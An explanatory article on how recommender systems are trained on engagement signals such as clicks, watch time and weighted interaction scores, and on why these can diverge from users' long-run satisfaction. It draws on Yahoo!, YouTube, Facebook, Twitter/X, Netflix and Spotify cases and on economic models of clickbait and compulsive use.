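# Short-term reward and long-run user satisfaction in recommender systems trained on user behaviour

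## How a recommender learns, and what long-run satisfaction means

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items to show a user and in what order. The items can be posts, videos, songs, news articles or products. Social feeds, video sites and music apps depend on recommenders, and the largest recommenders pick from billions of items each time someone opens the app. Engineers train statistical models on records of how people responded to earlier recommendations, and the models' predictions, rather than an editor, determine what each person sees next.

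Most of those records are of engagement: clicks, likes, replies, watch time and session length. Engagement data arrive within seconds and in huge quantities, but the company usually has no record of whether people, looking back after some months, think the service was worth their time. Engineers therefore optimise engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for that judgement. People in the industry know that the two can differ. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a paper from the streaming service Spotify, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) write that companies almost invariably train their algorithms on short-term metrics, then use them to manage much longer relationships with users.

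### One request through a feed

Instagram's Explore page, which hundreds of millions of people visit each day to find something new, is a convenient example because Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) describes every stage of its recommender. When a user opens the page, the system narrows down billions of posts in steps, because running a large model on all of them would take far too long.

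Retrieval comes first and collects a few thousand candidate posts from several sources. Some sources follow simple rules, such as taking trending posts. Others use a two-tower network, a pair of neural networks in which one turns the user into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a post. Training brings a user's numbers close to those of posts the user engaged with, and retrieval can then look up the nearest posts. Because a post's numbers do not depend on the user, the system can compute them in advance, which makes retrieval faster. However, this separation prevents the network from using information about how this user has interacted with this kind of post, which Meta describes as usually the most powerful information.

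A light model then cuts the thousands of candidates to 100. Its training target is the output of the heavier model behind it, so it learns to guess which posts the heavier model would place at the top. The heavier model takes the remaining 100 and predicts, for each, the probability of several responses. A formula that Meta calls the value model adds the predictions up:

score = w_click · P(click) + w_like · P(like) − w_see-less · P(see less) + …

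Engineers tune each weight w. A larger weight on likes produces a feed with more posts that people are likely to like. Before the list appears on the screen, a last pass removes or demotes posts that may be harmful and applies rules such as not showing the same author twice in a row.

A recommender learns from how users respond to the items it shows. *OneMall* (2026) explains that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, creates one training example each time it shows a user an item, pairing data on the user and the item with the user's response. Meta can retrain Explore's models every hour on new examples. The retrained models choose the next lists of items, and users' responses to those lists provide the next examples. The log therefore contains responses to the items the recommender showed, but no information about the items it passed over.

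Other feeds differ mainly in scale and detail. The social network X has published the code of its "For You" feed on GitHub, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported. X's description of the May 2026 version (X, 2026) lists fifteen responses that a model predicts for each post, including replying, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The feed again ranks posts by a weighted sum of these predictions, with negative weights on muting, blocking and reporting. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's system narrows billions of documents to tens of thousands and has about 120 milliseconds to score those before the ranking model takes over.

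Some companies are trying to remove the stages. Kuaishou's OneRec is a single model that generates the list directly, and by mid-2025 it handled a quarter of all requests in the company's main apps, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). But the staged pattern has partly returned. Users who were shown OneRec's own top picks directly spent about as much time in the app as under the old pipeline (+0.01%). When a separate scoring model chose among 512 candidates generated by OneRec, time in the app rose by 0.54%, as *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) points out.

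### Reward, policy and horizon

The reward is the number a recommender is trained to increase. It can be as simple as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, or it can combine several user responses. The policy is the rule the recommender uses to choose items based on its data about a user. On Explore, the policy is the whole funnel.

The simplest way to learn a policy is the contextual bandit. The name comes from the gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and has to find out which pays best. The learner receives a context x, such as the user's history and the time of day, picks an item a, collects a reward r, and starts afresh with the next request. For each context it looks for the item that maximises the expected reward:

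E[r | x, a]

In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) treat a member's visit as the context, the titles on display as the action, and plays, skips and thumbs-up as the source of the reward.

Explore's value model has the same kind of objective. If every response i earns w_i points, the expected number of points is the sum of w_i · P(i | x, a), which is the score in the formula above. (A full bandit algorithm also shows some items whose appeal is uncertain, in order to gather data on them.)

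A bandit leaves out what a recommendation does to later visits. Reinforcement learning (RL) includes it. The user now has a state, for instance which shows she already follows and how active she has been, and each recommendation can change that state. The policy maximises the expected sum of rewards over the whole sequence of steps:

E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …]

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward r₀ counts, so the objective is the same as a bandit's. Near γ = 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The horizon is how far ahead rewards still count appreciably. A common rule of thumb puts it at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten for γ = 0.9 and fewer than two for γ = 0.4.

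Suppose a recommender has to choose between two podcasts for one listener. She would listen to a gossip special for 20 minutes and never return to it. She would listen to a history series for only 10 minutes at first, but there is a 30% chance that she would then listen for 30 minutes a week over the next eight weeks, an expected 9 minutes a week. A bandit with immediate listening minutes as its reward picks the special. With one step per week and a discount factor of γ = 0.4, the series is worth 10 + 9 × 0.67 ≈ 16 discounted minutes, still less than the special's 20. With γ = 0.9, the series is worth more, at 10 + 9 × 5.13 ≈ 56. The example is invented, but Maystre and colleagues report the same pattern among Spotify's listeners, where the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they are most likely to stick with.

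How far ahead a system looks depends on both its discount factor, γ, and the length of a step. Maystre and colleagues cite two earlier systems with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 in which each recommendation is a step. Even at 0.9, a reward sixty recommendations away keeps less than 0.2% of its weight. Such a system uses RL but is still nearly myopic, the usual term for a system that counts only the next response. By contrast, Spotify's own system aims at listening over 60 days.

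Lengthening the horizon does not change what the reward measures. The podcast calculation adds up minutes at every value of γ, even if the horizon is a year.

### Engagement, retention and satisfaction

Three quantities that a recommender might increase are easy to confuse. Short-term engagement is what the user does with an item in the current session. Retention is whether and how often the user returns over weeks or months. It is a long-run measure, but it still measures engagement. Long-run satisfaction is how far the user, on reflection and over time, judges that using the service was worth it.

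Short-term reward and long-run satisfaction often rise and fall together. A man who wants to bake bread is shown a video on sourdough, watches all of it and saves it. He comes back most weekends for more. A year later he bakes regularly and is glad he found the channel.

Short-term engagement, retention and satisfaction can also each favour a different item. Suppose a woman's feed has room for one of three videos tonight. A clip of two celebrities quarrelling would keep her watching longest this evening, although such clips irritate her and she opens the app less after seeing them. A drama serial with a cliffhanger in each episode would get fewer minutes tonight but would bring her back every evening for two months, and afterwards she would wish she had spent those evenings differently. A four-minute video on fixing a dripping tap would get little watch time and give her no reason to return,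 but it is the only one she would still be thankful for next year. Ranking by short-term engagement would put the celebrity clip first, ranking by retention would favour the serial, and ranking by satisfaction would favour the repair video.

Industry writing tends to treat retention and satisfaction as the same thing. Pan and colleagues call retention Netflix's "north star" because members should stay if they are satisfied, though they find it impractical to optimise directly and use proxies instead. The reasoning has some force for a monthly subscription, where staying costs money, but members who stay are not necessarily satisfied. They may stay out of habit or because somebody else in the household watches. Users of a free app don't even have to decide whether to keep paying. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) go further in *PrefRec*. They define long-term engagement as the number of items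 a user consumes per visit and the frequency of visits, and they take growth in both as a sign that the user is satisfied with the recommendations, a standard by which the woman with the drama serial would count as satisfied.

### Behaviour and judgement as evidence of preference

Such differences reflect two ways of finding out what a person wants. Revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's actions, for example that she wanted to watch a video because she watched it to the end. Stated preference is what the person says she wants, in a survey or through a control such as a "show less" button.

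Behavioural data is plentiful and requires no extra effort from users, but it is ambiguous. In its public account of how Facebook's Feed works, Meta notes that a like is strong evidence of value from some people, while time spent reading may be better evidence for those who never use the button. The Feed combines over 100 prediction models, and Meta acknowledges that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of what a post is worth to someone. Users' statements about what they value are more direct, but there are far fewer of them, and people may describe the tastes they would like to have. Large feeds therefore tend to use both. Meta, for example, also asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what others will find worthwhile. Some signals are both behaviour and statement, such as pressing "not interested" on X.

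Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, and compared the answers with the heuristics it had previously used to infer interest. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), only 48.3% of the videos that the heuristics marked as a match were also a match according to the user. The heuristics also missed more than half of the videos that users called a match. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the accuracy of the heuristics, not the full ranking model. Viewers also gave their opinions seconds after watching, which is very different from making a judgement over months.

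The phrase "human preferences" is also ambiguous in the research literature. Some papers use it for behaviour that the researchers interpret as preference. Others use it for explicit judgements, made either by users or by hired labellers who compare two items and mark the better one. Labellers give their judgements directly, but they won't be affected by the result.

In PrefRec, whose full title includes "Recommender Systems with Human Preferences", Xue and colleagues propose that a teacher compare two stretches of user behaviour and mark the better one, and that a model learn the reward from these comparisons. They present this as the framework that worked for ChatGPT. In their experiment, however, the teacher was a script. It compared stretches of behaviour from 20,000 pairs of users by how far session length and frequency of return exceeded each user's own average. Nobody asked the users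 anything and no person judged the pairs, so the "human preferences" in the title amount to a preference for more engagement.

### Why satisfaction is rarely observed

Recommenders learn from early signals partly because long-run satisfaction takes time to observe. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) explains that the full long-run reward may take several weeks to arrive, which slows learning, while early proxies reflect the real goal only imperfectly. Pan and colleagues explain that a Netflix member may watch a few minutes of a series on the first day and need weeks to finish it, and that not every member who finishes a show gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A recommender that waited for this feedback would run on an outdated policy and do particularly badly with new titles.

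Even when a good outcome arrives, it is hard to tell which recommendation led to it. Maystre and colleagues give the example of a listener who is devoted to a podcast after 60 days. The cause might be the recommendation that introduced the show, later ones that brought it up again, or a playlist that came before the discovery. The introduction's value also depends on the reminders, since the listener might have forgotten the show without them. In addition, separate teams run the home page, the search results and the playlists, each with its own immediate target.

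Any single recommendation has a tiny effect on long-run satisfaction. Maystre and colleagues liken measuring it to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. Companies test changes with A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product. Even in large A/B tests, the effects of substantial, lasting changes to the recommendations often can't be distinguished from natural variation in user behaviour.

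These difficulties affect even outcomes that a company can log, such as minutes of listening over two months or a renewed subscription. No logged event shows whether users are glad, in retrospect, to have spent a year with an app. The company has to ask them, and Meta describes the survey feedback it gets as "extremely sparse". Meta weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond, which helps as long as the company can observe how they differ from those who do. A survey inside the feed also misses people who have stopped opening it.

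## Short-term rewards: clicks, watch time and weighted scores

The click is the simplest of the early signals that stand in for satisfaction. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes one of the best-documented systems built on clicks, LinUCB, a contextual bandit for choosing news on the Yahoo! front page.

### A news bandit, step by step

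Yahoo!'s front page had a panel with one large featured story. Human editors kept a small pool of articles and refreshed it every hour, and the algorithm had to choose which article to feature for each visitor. A click earned a reward of 1 and no click earned 0, so an article's expected reward was its click rate. On each visit LinUCB goes through five steps:

1. It describes the visitor by a short list of numbers, x. In the Yahoo! tests, five of the numbers measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was always 1.
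2. For each article a, it estimates this visitor's click rate as xᵀθ_a, a weighted sum of the numbers in x. It fits the weights θ_a to earlier visitors' clicks by ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps the weights small while data are scarce.
3. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that the article's total is xᵀθ_a + α·√(xᵀA_a⁻¹x). The matrix A_a summarises the visitors who have seen the article, and the bonus shrinks as more visitors like this one see it. Engineers choose α, which sets how much the system explores.
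4. It features the article with the highest total.
5. It observes the reward r and updates that article's records: A_a grows by xxᵀ, a second record b_a grows by r·x, and the new weights are θ_a = A_a⁻¹b_a.

Without the bonus, an article that happened to get no clicks in its first ten showings might never get another chance.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on a log of about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009, during which Yahoo! had chosen which article to feature at random. They replayed the log and counted a visit only if the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had seen. LinUCB's click rate was about 80% higher than that of random choice and 12.5% higher than that of a simpler bandit that ignored who the visitor was.

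The paper introduces personalisation as a way to improve user satisfaction, then designs the algorithm to maximise clicks. Using clicks in place of satisfaction was fairly safe on Yahoo!'s front page because editors had already chosen every article in the pool, a filter that is missing on platforms where anybody can post.

### Why more data does not help

Suppose the pool holds two articles. Headline A promises more than its article delivers. It gets clicks from 12% of visitors, and 30% of those who click are satisfied. Headline B is plainer. It gets clicks from only 8% of visitors, but 80% of those who click are satisfied. Out of every hundred visitors, A satisfies 3.6 and B satisfies 6.4.

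LinUCB can be followed by hand if all visitors are treated as alike, so that x is the number 1. After n showings, the estimated click rate is clicks/(n + 1) and the bonus is α/√(n + 1). Suppose α is 1 and each article has been shown 100 times. A has 12 clicks, so its estimate and bonus total 0.119 + 0.100 ≈ 0.218. B has 8 clicks and a total of 0.079 + 0.100 ≈ 0.179, so the bandit features A. Each further showing reduces A's bonus, and once A has been shown roughly 290 times, its total falls below 0.179 and the bandit features B again. This happens less and less often. If the estimates stay close to the true rates, the bandit will show B only about 600 times in the first million visits.

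The algorithm is working correctly, because A has the higher click rate. The bonus protects against errors in the estimated click rates, and a longer log only makes A's lead more certain. In a million showings, A gets 120,000 clicks. Of these, 84,000 end in disappointment, but the log records them the same way as the 36,000 satisfied ones. If the reward were 1 for a satisfied click and 0 for anything else, the same five steps would settle on B.

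### YouTube's move to watch time

YouTube had this problem on a large scale. In its 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told creators that its search results and suggestions had previously favoured videos that attracted views. This rewarded videos for getting clicks, for instance with suggestive thumbnails. In a later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. He clicks on one promising thumbnail after another but finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

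YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and its search ranking in October, according to its announcement *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched*. The new target was the time a viewer would spend watching the next video and those that followed, which extended the horizon from one click to a viewing session. Views immediately fell by 20%, while viewing time rose. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found.

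Watch time corrects the error in the headline example. If A and B are videos that satisfied viewers watch for six minutes and disappointed viewers leave after 20 seconds, A earns 0.24 minutes per showing and B earns 0.39, so B wins. But a third video, C, promises an answer and withholds it until the end. It has B's click rate of 8%, its viewers stay for 12 minutes on average, and 30% of them are glad they watched. C earns 0.96 minutes per showing and beats B, although it satisfies only 2.4 of every 100 people who are shown it.

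YouTube found errors of this kind too. In the later post, its author writes that "not all watchtime is equal" and admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. (Such an evening may or may not reflect what he wants, since a user's wants can conflict.) In 2015 the company noticed sensationalist tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Demoting such videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. If that figure is right, the ranking had been choosing videos that reduced watch time in the longer run, so it was a poor guide to long-run engagement as well as to satisfaction. YouTube later added viewers' survey ratings to its signals.

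### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook tried to reward a better kind of engagement, which it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). In January 2018 its head of News Feed, Mosseri, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people.

MSI gave each interaction a number of points. A like was worth one, and a reaction such as "love", "haha" or "angry" was worth five, a weight that Facebook had introduced in 2017, as Merril and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). A comment that the company classed as "significant" was worth thirty, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) gives multipliers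 of between 0.3 and 0.5 for interactions with people who were not the user's friends.

There was little basis for these numbers. In an internal note from December 2017, someone at Facebook asked how rigorous research could settle the weight of a like against a comment in little more than a month, according to a CNN Business article carried by the broadcaster KEYT. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant research had gone into MSI, that the company had tested several versions, and that likes, comments and shares had counted before.

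A reaction earned five points and a like earned one, so 21 angry faces outweighed 100 likes. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts one employee's early warning that the feed could fill with more controversial than agreeable posts and might invite spam and clickbait. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the press coverage. It argued that all reactions had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed. That is true of the feed as a whole, but ranking compares individual posts, and a post that mostly made people angry got the same five points per reaction as one that people loved.

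Facebook took years to change the weights. In 2019 it dropped a proposal to reduce them at the last moment, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reaction to one and a half likes, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. After it eventually set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, as Nieman Lab (2021) reports. A blogger's summary of the same documents, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that engagement did not change. If so, the extra weight on anger had been making the feed worse without producing the engagement it was meant to.

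Weights also affect which users have the most influence on the ranking. In Germano and colleagues' model, a click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or a share adds 1 + η. Suppose 100 people click on a sober article and 5 of them share it, while 80 click on a partisan one and 20 share it. The sober article leads by 100 to 80 when η = 0 but trails by 125 to 180 when η = 5. The model assumes that people with more extreme beliefs are more likely to like and share, so a higher η raises engagement but also moves extreme articles up the ranking and makes what people read less accurate.

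Germano and colleagues also compare surveys from Italy and the United States before and after the MSI change. People who relied on the internet for political information, and on Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions than those who did not. This fits the model, but many other things online changed in the same period, and comparing internet users with non-users cannot separate their effects from that of MSI.

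### Twitter's weights and what platforms disclose now

X, then still called Twitter, put much of its ranking code on GitHub in the spring of 2023. The accompanying documentation listed the weights by which the feed multiplied the predicted probability of each response:

| Predicted response | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
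| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 | 24 |
| Opening the conversation and liking or replying | 11 | 22 |
| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| "Show less often", muting or blocking | −74 | −148 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −738 |

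The weights look lopsided partly because some responses are rare. According to the documentation, Twitter originally set them so that each response contributed about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

Even so, the large weight on replies mattered. Suppose 10% of viewers would like a post and 0.2% would reply to it. Counting only those two responses, it scores 0.050 + 0.027 = 0.077. A post that starts a quarrel, with likes from 3% and replies from 2%, scores 0.015 + 0.270 = 0.285. The negative weights can reverse this order, but only if about one viewer in 1,800 reports the second post. A viewer who is annoyed but only writes an angry reply raises the post's score. Retweets are similarly ambiguous, since Twitter counted a retweet with a hostile comment like any other, as Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) point out in *Clickbait vs.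 Quality*.

More recent disclosures, such as X's 2026 list of fifteen responses, give more detail about which signals count than about how much each one counts. Meta sorts Facebook's prediction models into groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The top group includes models that predict clicking, reacting, sharing and watching. It also includes a successor to MSI, which predicts how likely the user is to "meaningfully interact" with the post. The model that predicts how likely she is to find the post worth her time is in a lower group.

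YouTube's current help page lists two goals for the system: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. It also lists signals, from watch history to survey responses, but gives no formula. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a YouTube director named Beaupré has said that no fixed formula exists and that the weights differ between people and even for the same person at different moments. Watch time may matter more on a television, and a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. A single table of weights like Twitter's would describe only an average for such a system.

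Some people in the industry object to describing ranking as engagement-driven. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, argue in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that feeds also use surveys, freshness and the content itself. Instagram also refuses to recommend some kinds of sensationalist or misleading posts, however much engagement they attract. The correction is fair, but they also accept that relying too heavily on engagement favours users' short-term interests and leads people to produce sensationalist material. Excluding certain posts also does not change how the others are scored.

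### Selection on error

Part of the problem is statistical and would arise even if nobody tried to exploit the score. Let S = V + E, where S is an item's score, V is its true value to the user, and E is the error, the part of the score that does not reflect value. This error is not sampling noise, since headline A's click rate can be exactly 12% and still misrepresent its value.

Suppose that V and E are independent across the available items and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The recommender finds an item with a score of 3. Its expected value is

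E[V | S = s] = s · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where the E[ ] on the left denotes an expected value, as before. The two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. The item's expected value is 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. An item can reach 3 by being extremely valuable, by having an extremely favourable error, or by being fairly high on both, and the last combination is by far the most common. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the value, the fraction falls to one fifth and a score of 3 indicates a value of only 0.6.

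The shortfall grows as the recommender chooses from a larger pool. With equal variances, the best-scoring of ten items has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected value of about 1.1. The best-scoring of a thousand has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected value of about 2.3. The most valuable of the thousand has an expected value of about 3.2. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

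But in this mild form, optimising the proxy is still worthwhile. An item worth 2.3 is much better than one picked at random, which is worth 0 on average, and a larger pool still yields a better item. The best argument for engagement ranking is that using an imperfect signal can be far better than using none.

The argument fails when a few items have enormous errors. Suppose we add one piece of bait to the thousand items, and its score gets an extra 10 points whatever its value. It will almost always rank first, but its expected value is 0, no better than a random pick.

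The average Facebook post scored a few hundred points, but some scored a billion or more, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. Facebook halved the scores of posts that its own systems judged to be bad, but Nieman Lab reports that half of an extremely high score was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. An employee wrote that the demotions of civic content were "not working".

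### Creators adapt to the score

The calculation above treats the pool of items as fixed. In practice, creators see which posts do well and make more like them, so large errors become more common after the platform starts to reward them.

The clearest documentary evidence comes from Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that in the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that publishers' most divisive material was going viral, which gave them an incentive to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, the company's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti blamed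 Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking. He had a commercial interest in the ranking, but his own post had done very well under the rule he was complaining about.

According to Flow's *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, an internal Facebook researcher wrote that political parties in Spain had learnt that harsh attacks on their opponents brought the most engagement. Some YouTube creators responded to the watch-time rules by shortening their videos, hoping that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this would not work. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, said that people would find some way to exploit any optimisation.

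Immorlica and colleagues analyse this adaptation as a game. Each creator chooses how much quality to put into a post and how many gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement. Quality makes the user better off and is expensive to produce, while tricks make her worse off and are cheap. In the paper's simplest example,

user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α
engagement = quality + tricks

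where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is what she gets from a post on which nobody has spent any effort. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement among those whose benefit to the user is not negative, and creators earn 1 if the platform shows their post.

If t and α are both 1 and tricks take no effort, a creator whose post has a quality of 0.5 can add tricks up to 1.5 before the user's benefit turns negative, which gives her an engagement score of 2. A rival with equal quality who stops at 1 scores only 1.5 and loses. Every creator therefore adds tricks up to the limit, and the user's benefit falls to 0. If the platform instead picked posts at random, neither tricks nor quality would improve a creator's chances, so creators would add neither, and the user would still get a benefit of 1. When all users are equally tolerant of tricks and α is positive, engagement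 ranking always leaves them worse off than random choice in this model. With two types of user, either method can be better for users.

In the model, better posts also contain more tricks, because people tolerate more of them in a good post before leaving. The best posts therefore have the most sensational headlines, and a user who has learnt to avoid anything that looks like clickbait would miss some of the best material.

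Less intuitively, when tricks take more effort, the average quality of what people consume goes down, because creators still have to match their rivals' engagement and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula could help, since creators would no longer waste effort guessing it. Meta, by contrast, deliberately says less about how it detects problematic posts, so that bad actors can't use the information. The theorem assumes that all users are equally tolerant and that the platform measures only engagement, so it gives little reason to publish the details of a filter.

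In the model, ranking by quality can produce more total engagement than ranking by engagement if creators respond to the ranking and users differ enough in their tolerance. Ranking by engagement is by definition the best way to get engagement from a fixed set of posts. But under these conditions, it leads each creator to target one narrow group and invest little in quality, because there are few users to win. Platforms can't observe quality directly, which is an obstacle to ranking by it.

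The model makes engagement ranking look better than it is, because it assumes that users can judge a post before they consume it and so never end up worse off than if they had left. Clickbait works because people can't judge posts in advance. The model leaves out readers like the 70% of A's who were disappointed.

The empirical check in the paper is weak. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated how angry each post's author seemed, and compared these ratings with the number of likes. They used anger as a proxy for tricks and likes as a proxy for quality. Angrier posts had more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if angry posts were no better than others and simply attracted more likes.

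## Why longer use can mean a worse-off user

Even without a misleading headline, people can spend longer on videos than they would like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will put it out of reach. Refilling might have been right if the bowl had held salad. A platform that recommends more of whatever people consume risks making the host's mistake.

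### Two selves in one session

In the paper's model, a user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The forward-looking self knows what she wants from the visit and what else she could do with the time. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while she still wants more.
- W is the value of the time an item takes, if she spent it elsewhere.
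- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants another.
- p is the chance, after each item, that impulse carries her on to the next one before she can consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the user still wants more. She watches one item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so she watches 1/(1 − q) items on average. She gains v from each item and gives up W, so this phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

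In the second phase she has had enough. Further items give her nothing but still take up time worth W. If the last item she wanted did not appeal to her impulsive self, she leaves at once. Otherwise she watches another, and the same can happen again after that one. The expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

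expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app. If she expects negative utility, she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, only p remains to vary:

| Chance that impulse forces one more item (p) | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |
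| Above 5/7 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tried increasingly compulsive content would see sessions grow from 5 items to 7.5 and then lose the user altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this sudden departure to a smoker going "cold turkey". They prove more generally that if a platform can vary only p, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of zero. Real users value their time differently, so they would leave at different points.

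The model assumes that the user correctly estimates what a visit will be worth, so on average she is never worse off than if she had stayed away. She can still be worse off than she would be with less compulsive content. Someone who opens an app intending to stay five minutes and regularly stays for an hour could be worse off on average than if they had stayed away. The model also leaves out habit, since what the user watches today does not affect what she wants tomorrow.

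The model explains regretted screen time without relying on the common explanation that platforms earn advertising revenue from it. Its platform wants only to make users happy, but it observes how long they stay and not what they gain, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users. That assumption would be reasonable at p = 0. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank feeds for users' benefit would make the same mistake if she had only their activity to go on. A company could therefore give up advertising and still serve its users badly. Kleinberg and colleagues don't dispute that the profit motive can add to the harm.

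### Why session data are not enough

In the table, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the average session from 5 items to 6 and lowers utility from 2.5 to 1.5. If p stays at 0 and better content raises q from 0.8 to 5/6, the average session also grows to 6 items, but utility rises to 3. An A/B test that measured average session length would show the same gain in both cases.

Looking at the whole distribution of session lengths does not solve the problem. A session is the sum of its two phases, so swapping the values of p and q leaves the distribution unchanged. Suppose v is 4 and W is 1 on two services. The first has a q of 0.8 and a p of 0.5, and the second has these two values swapped. Sessions on both average 6 items and follow the same distribution, but a visit is worth 14 on the first service and 2 on the second.

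Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) call this difficulty an inversion problem in *The Inversion Problem*. It arises when the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behaviour, so someone has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. They imagine a "smart pantry" that watches what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry reliably restocks milk, but its owner can't resist Doritos and used to protect himself by buying only small bags, which the pantry gradually replaces with large ones. More months of data would improve its predictions of what he will eat, but would not reveal what he wants to have in the house.

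A few seconds of viewing can be just as ambiguous. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines a man who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more like it. It may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time, or he may have watched it because he hated it. Or he may not have watched it, because his wife had started talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds would recommend similar videos in every case.

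Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare inferring preferences from clicks to using sonar. A submarine's crew can turn the return times of sound waves into distances only because physicists know how sound travels through water. To turn clicks into preferences, engineers would need a theory of how preferences produce clicks. Combining more measured quantities in one score does not replace that theory if none of them is the real goal. Twitter's long table of weights, for example, applied only to predictions of behaviour.

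Even a crude theory of user behavior can help. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page, even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this bias by tracking people's eyes, and engineers could then allow for it when ranking results. For feeds, the paper proposes comparing actions that differ in how automatic they are. If people often click on a certain kind of article but rarely finish it, many of the clicks are probably impulsive. The paper also gives commenting as an example of a more deliberate action, but the angry replies that raised posts' scores on Twitter suggest that people comment on impulse too.

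### When engagement and utility rise together

Higher engagement is not always a bad sign. The rise in q from 0.8 to 5/6 lengthened sessions and left the user better off, and an increase in v would have added to her gain. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users almost the highest utility available on a platform that serves what they call salad, where no content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value.

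Content can also become more tempting and more valuable at the same time, as when a documentary maker learns to tell a story well. Let v = 1.5 + p, with W and q as in the table, so that value rises by the same amount as temptation. As p rises from 0 to about 0.55, engagement is a good guide to utility, because the average session grows from 5 items to 6.2 while utility rises from 2.5 to 4.0. Beyond that, engagement is a bad guide, because sessions keep growing but utility falls, reaching zero when sessions average about 12 items.

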